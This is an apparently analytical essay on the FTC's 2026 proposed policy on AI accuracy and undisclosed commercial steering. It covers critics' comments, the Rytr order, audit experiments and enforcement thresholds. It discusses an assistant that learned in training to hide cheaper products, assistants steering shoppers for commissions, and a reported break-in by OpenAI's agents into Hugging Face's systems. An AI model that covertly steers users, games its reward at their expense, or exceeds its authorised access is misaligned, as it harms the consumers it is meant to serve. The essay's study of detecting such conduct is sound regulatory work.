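An assistant that favours the $119 drill because of a commission is pursuing an objective that the shopper didn't set and may not expect. The FTC's reasoning doesn't depend on whether that objective is political. Moriarty gives a nearly identical example, suggesting that users might reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests and not those of advertisers. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington on Inside Privacy, likewise describes the FTC's target as "ideological or other objectives".

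Moriarty also sees a problem with holding a company liable for what it left unsaid. In the 1980s, FTC staff argued that International Harvester had deceived farmers by selling tractors without warning that hot fuel could spray out. They reasoned that offering a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The Commission rejected this argument because it feared that deception would then have almost no limits, and found the silence unfair instead. The 2026 proposal also relies on a broad implied promise.

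Commercial steering may be easier to fit into the older law than ideological steering. An assistant that answers "Which drill should I buy?" has made a recommendation, so the case doesn't rest only on what the assistant failed to say. It is also easier to prove that a company earned $12 from a sale than that it had an ideology. But the FTC has not said that it will use the proposal this way, and Moriarty doubts that the current commissioners will pursue AI companies aggressively.

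### OpenAI's promise about its ads

Implied promises matter less when a company has made an express one. OpenAI has promised that ads in ChatGPT are clearly labelled and separate from the answer, and that they do not influence it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* explains that the FTC judges such statements by the overall message they convey to an ordinary consumer. The agency has challenged hundreds of privacy policies on that basis, though most of those cases settled.

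Anyone with an account that shows ads can check whether the ads are labeled and kept separate from the answers. An outside audit has already found that they are separate. Testing whether the ads influence the answers requires an experiment. OpenAI could turn off ads for a random half of accounts, withhold any advertiser information from the model for those accounts, and compare how often ChatGPT recommends the advertised brands in each half.

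Suppose the model normally recommends an advertised brand in 20% of answers to relevant questions. With 1,000 questions in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,300 questions in each half. Even then, finding no difference would not rule out an effect of half a point, and the experiment would not detect any preference for advertisers that the model acquired in training.

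Outsiders could compare the free version with a paid, ad-free version, but the two may use different models or settings. They could also check whether a brand appears in more answers after its advertising campaign begins, though other publicity at the time might have the same effect.

If a good experiment found an influence of two points, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. It presumes that express claims matter to consumers, so it wouldn't need a survey showing that people expect unsponsored answers. It also wouldn't have to prove that anyone bought a worse product. Companies that have promised nothing are harder to sue, so their lawyers have a reason to avoid clear promises. The FTC's theory of implied promises would weaken that incentive.

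### Objections to the proposal

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that AI outputs have no accurate version from which a company could depart. Accuracy makes sense for a program that classifies medical images, they write, because testers know the right answers. But a language model becomes useful only after its developer has made many choices about what to reward, so there is no unaltered model to compare it with.

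Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, similarly argues that advice on a marriage can have many defensible answers. Sayyed would limit the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

This is a serious objection to policing ideology, but it is less of a problem for sponsorship. An auditor can ask the same model the same question with and without a sponsor, without judging which drill is best. The unsponsored answer still reflects the developer's choices, but those choices are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain a difference between the answers.

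The evidence about what consumers expect is thinner. The FTC cites a report that over 90% of users don't check AI outputs. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on the systems, but not what they believe about the systems' objectives. Some of the quoted marketing, such as "Meet your thinking partner", is the kind of vague boast that the FTC normally assumes nobody takes literally. The only support for the claim that companies secretly distort facts is a news story about one employee's remarks. Sayyed thinks the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence about each company's customers.

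The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre often sceptical of regulation, adds that the major companies warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". But a warning about errors doesn't disclose a commission. Someone who knows that an accountant can make mistakes may still assume that the accountant isn't paid to recommend a particular bank.

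A survey on commercial steering would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show shoppers an assistant's recommendation, ask whether they think anyone paid for it, and then ask whether a $12 commission would change their choice. If very few shoppers assumed the advice was impartial, the case for deception would be much weaker.

Critics also rely on the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. ICLE argues that AI companies exercise the same kind of editorial judgment and cites lower courts that protected search engines' rankings. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF imagine a federal agency ordering newspapers to stop slanting their coverage or print a prominent disclaimer. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* compares the proposal to a February 2026 FTC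 warning to Apple News, which suggested that the app's choice of stories might deceive users.

The newspaper comparison is persuasive for political slant, but less so for a newspaper that takes $12 for each sale from a product review without telling its readers. Courts give advertising less First Amendment protection than other speech, and they give fraud none. The critics accept that the FTC may act against false marketing claims, which would cover OpenAI's promise. It is less certain that a paid recommendation inside a generated answer counts as advertising, and the Supreme Court has not decided how far the First Amendment protects AI outputs.

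Sayyed also criticises the FTC for applying its principle selectively. The proposal exempts refusals on safety grounds, although these can also keep users from getting what they asked for. Sayyed would make any undisclosed objective actionable if there is evidence that consumers expected otherwise and that the difference matters to them. That version is politically neutral and would cover commissions.

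### Rytr and responsibility for tools

Whoever brings such a case has to decide whom to accuse. The FTC's treatment of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, shows how much the answer can change with the agency's leadership.

In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint about Rytr's tool for writing product reviews. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews with specific claims unrelated to what the user had typed. Rytr accepted a consent order, a settlement that the FTC can enforce. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the unfairness test requires proof of substantial injury, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might use a general-purpose tool to deceive.

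Ferguson became chairman in 2025. According to Holland & Knight, the administration used its AI Action Plan that July to tell the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order on its own initiative, something it appears to have done only once or twice before in two decades.

Nine months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Ferguson sounded much stricter. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that on 25 September 2026 Ferguson said companies answer for what their agents do and that "audit trails tell the real story". He said nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what somebody told it to do, and he objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to escape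 blame.

The two positions are compatible if responsibility belongs to whoever gives the instructions. A Rytr customer who asked for a fake review would answer for it, and a company that sent out an agent would answer for what the agent did. On this view, a shop that tells a rented model to push the $119 drill is responsible for the result, and the model's developer generally is not.

That is a sensible starting point, but in some cases it assigns developers too little responsibility. In the flight tests, models responded very differently to the same soft instruction, so the developer's training affects how much harm a deployer's instruction can do. A developer that advertises a model as loyal to users while selling businesses a way to steer it would also be responsible for its own misleading claim. A deployer may not control how the underlying model behaves, but Arnold & Porter warns that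 businesses that adapt someone else's model could still face enforcement. The deployer can at least test the model before using it, and it usually collects the commission.

### Steering that nobody ordered

Ferguson's comparison with a tool doesn't cover an agent that does something nobody told it to do. Suppose a company deploys a sales assistant that it trained by rewarding completed purchases, and the assistant learns to leave out cheaper products. Nobody at the company told it to do this or expected it to. Whether the company has broken the law depends partly on whether the law requires intent.

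| Rule | Does the company have to have intended it? |
| --- | --- |
| US deception test | No |
| US unfairness test | No |
| US abusiveness test | The statute doesn't mention intent, though it may affect whether an advantage is unreasonable |
| EU directive, misleading omissions | No |
| EU directive, undue influence | Not always, but courts consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune |
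| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An effect can be enough, though the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument |
| Fraud under US common law | Yes, or at least recklessness |
| US federal computer hacking law | Yes, for intentional access without authorisation |

The consumer protection tests mostly concern what happened to the consumer, so they can cover a habit an AI system learned in training. By contrast, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents, even though an agent's actions are not independent of its creators.

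The FTC's proposal is unclear about a sales assistant that has learned to hide cheap products. The proposal targets deliberate steering and excludes errors that come from technological limits. The assistant's behavior fits neither description, because the deployer deliberately chose the training reward but did not choose the result.

To decide whether errors amount to a violation, an auditor can check whom they favour. If the assistant recommends the wrong drill 100 times and about 50 of those mistakes earn the deployer a larger commission, bad luck or poor technology is a reasonable explanation. If 90 of them do, the effect on users is the same as if someone had ordered the assistant to favour the deployer. The pattern could still have an innocent cause, such as longer product descriptions for expensive drills, so the auditor should also test the version of the model from before its sales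 training.

Intent and knowledge matter more for the penalty. In a case based only on Section 5, the FTC can order a company to stop, but to win refunds it generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. That is much harder to show against a company that fixes the steering within a week of discovering it than against one that reads an auditor's report and keeps collecting commissions for a year. The report can therefore matter even if it leads to no immediate action, because it establishes when the company knew.

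This gives companies an incentive not to look for problems. Regulators could reduce that incentive by treating a failure to run basic tests as evidence against a company, and by being lenient with companies that find problems themselves and report them.

### Setting a threshold for small losses

In the earlier example, the auditor found a three-point effect. If one million people a year ask the assistant about drills and always follow its advice, the instruction leads 30,000 of them to spend $30 too much. They lose $900,000 in total, and the deployer collects an extra $360,000 in commissions.

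The average loss is 90 cents per shopper, so a rule that exempted average losses below $1 would clear the deployer, even though each affected shopper lost $30.

A threshold based on the total loss avoids this problem, but on a large platform, the loss that crosses it can be too small per shopper to measure reliably. With 500 million shoppers, a threshold of $500,000 is a tenth of a cent each, or one misdirected drill buyer in 30,000. A slight change in the model's wording might cause a loss that size.

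It makes sense to set two requirements. The effect should be large enough to recur in a second test and to exceed the ordinary variation between versions of the model. The total loss should also exceed the cost of the cheapest remedy that works. If the deployer can delete the instruction for $20,000, a loss of $900,000 easily meets the second requirement. The threshold therefore falls as remedies get cheaper, which suits software, where many remedies cost very little.

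### Counting free access as a benefit

The deployer may argue that commissions pay for a free assistant. This is relevant to a claim of unfairness, because benefits can outweigh injury, but it is not a defence to deception.

Where benefits count, they should include only those funded by the extra revenue from concealment. Suppose the assistant earns $10 million a year in commissions. In the eBook experiment, more than four fifths of the chatbot's persuasive effect survived labels and a warning. If the same were true for drills, the deployer would keep about $8 million after disclosing its commissions, so revenue from concealment would fund at most $2 million of the service.

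The amount of that money doesn't show what it is worth to users, because people may value a free service at much more or much less than it costs to provide. A deployer could tell a random sample of users about the commissions, then offer them a commission-free version for $1, $3 or $5 a month. If most of them kept the free version even when the alternative cost only $1, the deployer would have decent evidence that they accept the bargain, though some might keep it only because they can't afford the dollar.

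Totals also don't show how losses are distributed. Suppose an assistant gives each of its one million users $5 worth of free service a year, and funds this by steering 1,000 of them into loans that each cost $3,000 too much. The $5 million in benefits exceeds the $3 million in losses, so the practice passes a simple comparison, including the one in the five-condition definition of exploitation. Few people would think that acceptable, particularly if the 1,000 were already in debt. A regulator should therefore look at the largest individual losses as well as the total, and be reluctant to let small conveniences for many people offset serious losses for a few.

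### The cost of a false accusation

Overly strict enforcement also harms users. ICLE warns that a broad approach to deception could lead AI companies to offer people less information. An assistant whose owner fears a lawsuit might stop naming products at all, and the shopper would have to find the $89 drill alone. ICLE also argues that competition pushes companies to fix bad chatbots, citing Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticized its ideologically charged false outputs. But that happened because people could see the outputs were wrong, whereas users are unlikely to leave an assistant over steering they haven't noticed.

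Mufarrige, an FTC official, has argued that a responsible agency should ask whether an action will bring real benefits compared with not taking it. A simple formula can help with this. Let H be the loss that an action would prevent if the finding is right, C the harm it would do if the finding is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H)

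In the drill case, H is $900,000. A private letter asking the deployer to explain its results might cost an innocent company $100,000 in staff time and legal advice. If a letter is enough to end real steering, it is worth sending when p is above 10%. A public lawsuit might cost an innocent company and its users $2.7 million, so p should be above 75% before one is filed. These amounts are invented to illustrate why the same evidence can justify an inquiry but not an accusation.

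The probability also depends on how many assistants an auditor has tested. Suppose 20 out of 200 assistants steer their users, and the test catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 assistants that steer users and 9 that don't, so a given finding has only a 64% chance of being right, which is enough to justify sending a letter but not filing a lawsuit.

Repeating the test on those 25 assistants with new questions would leave about 13 guilty ones and usually no innocent ones, which would raise the probability to about 97%. The second round should use a different judge to score the replies, because a faulty judge would probably make the same mistakes twice.
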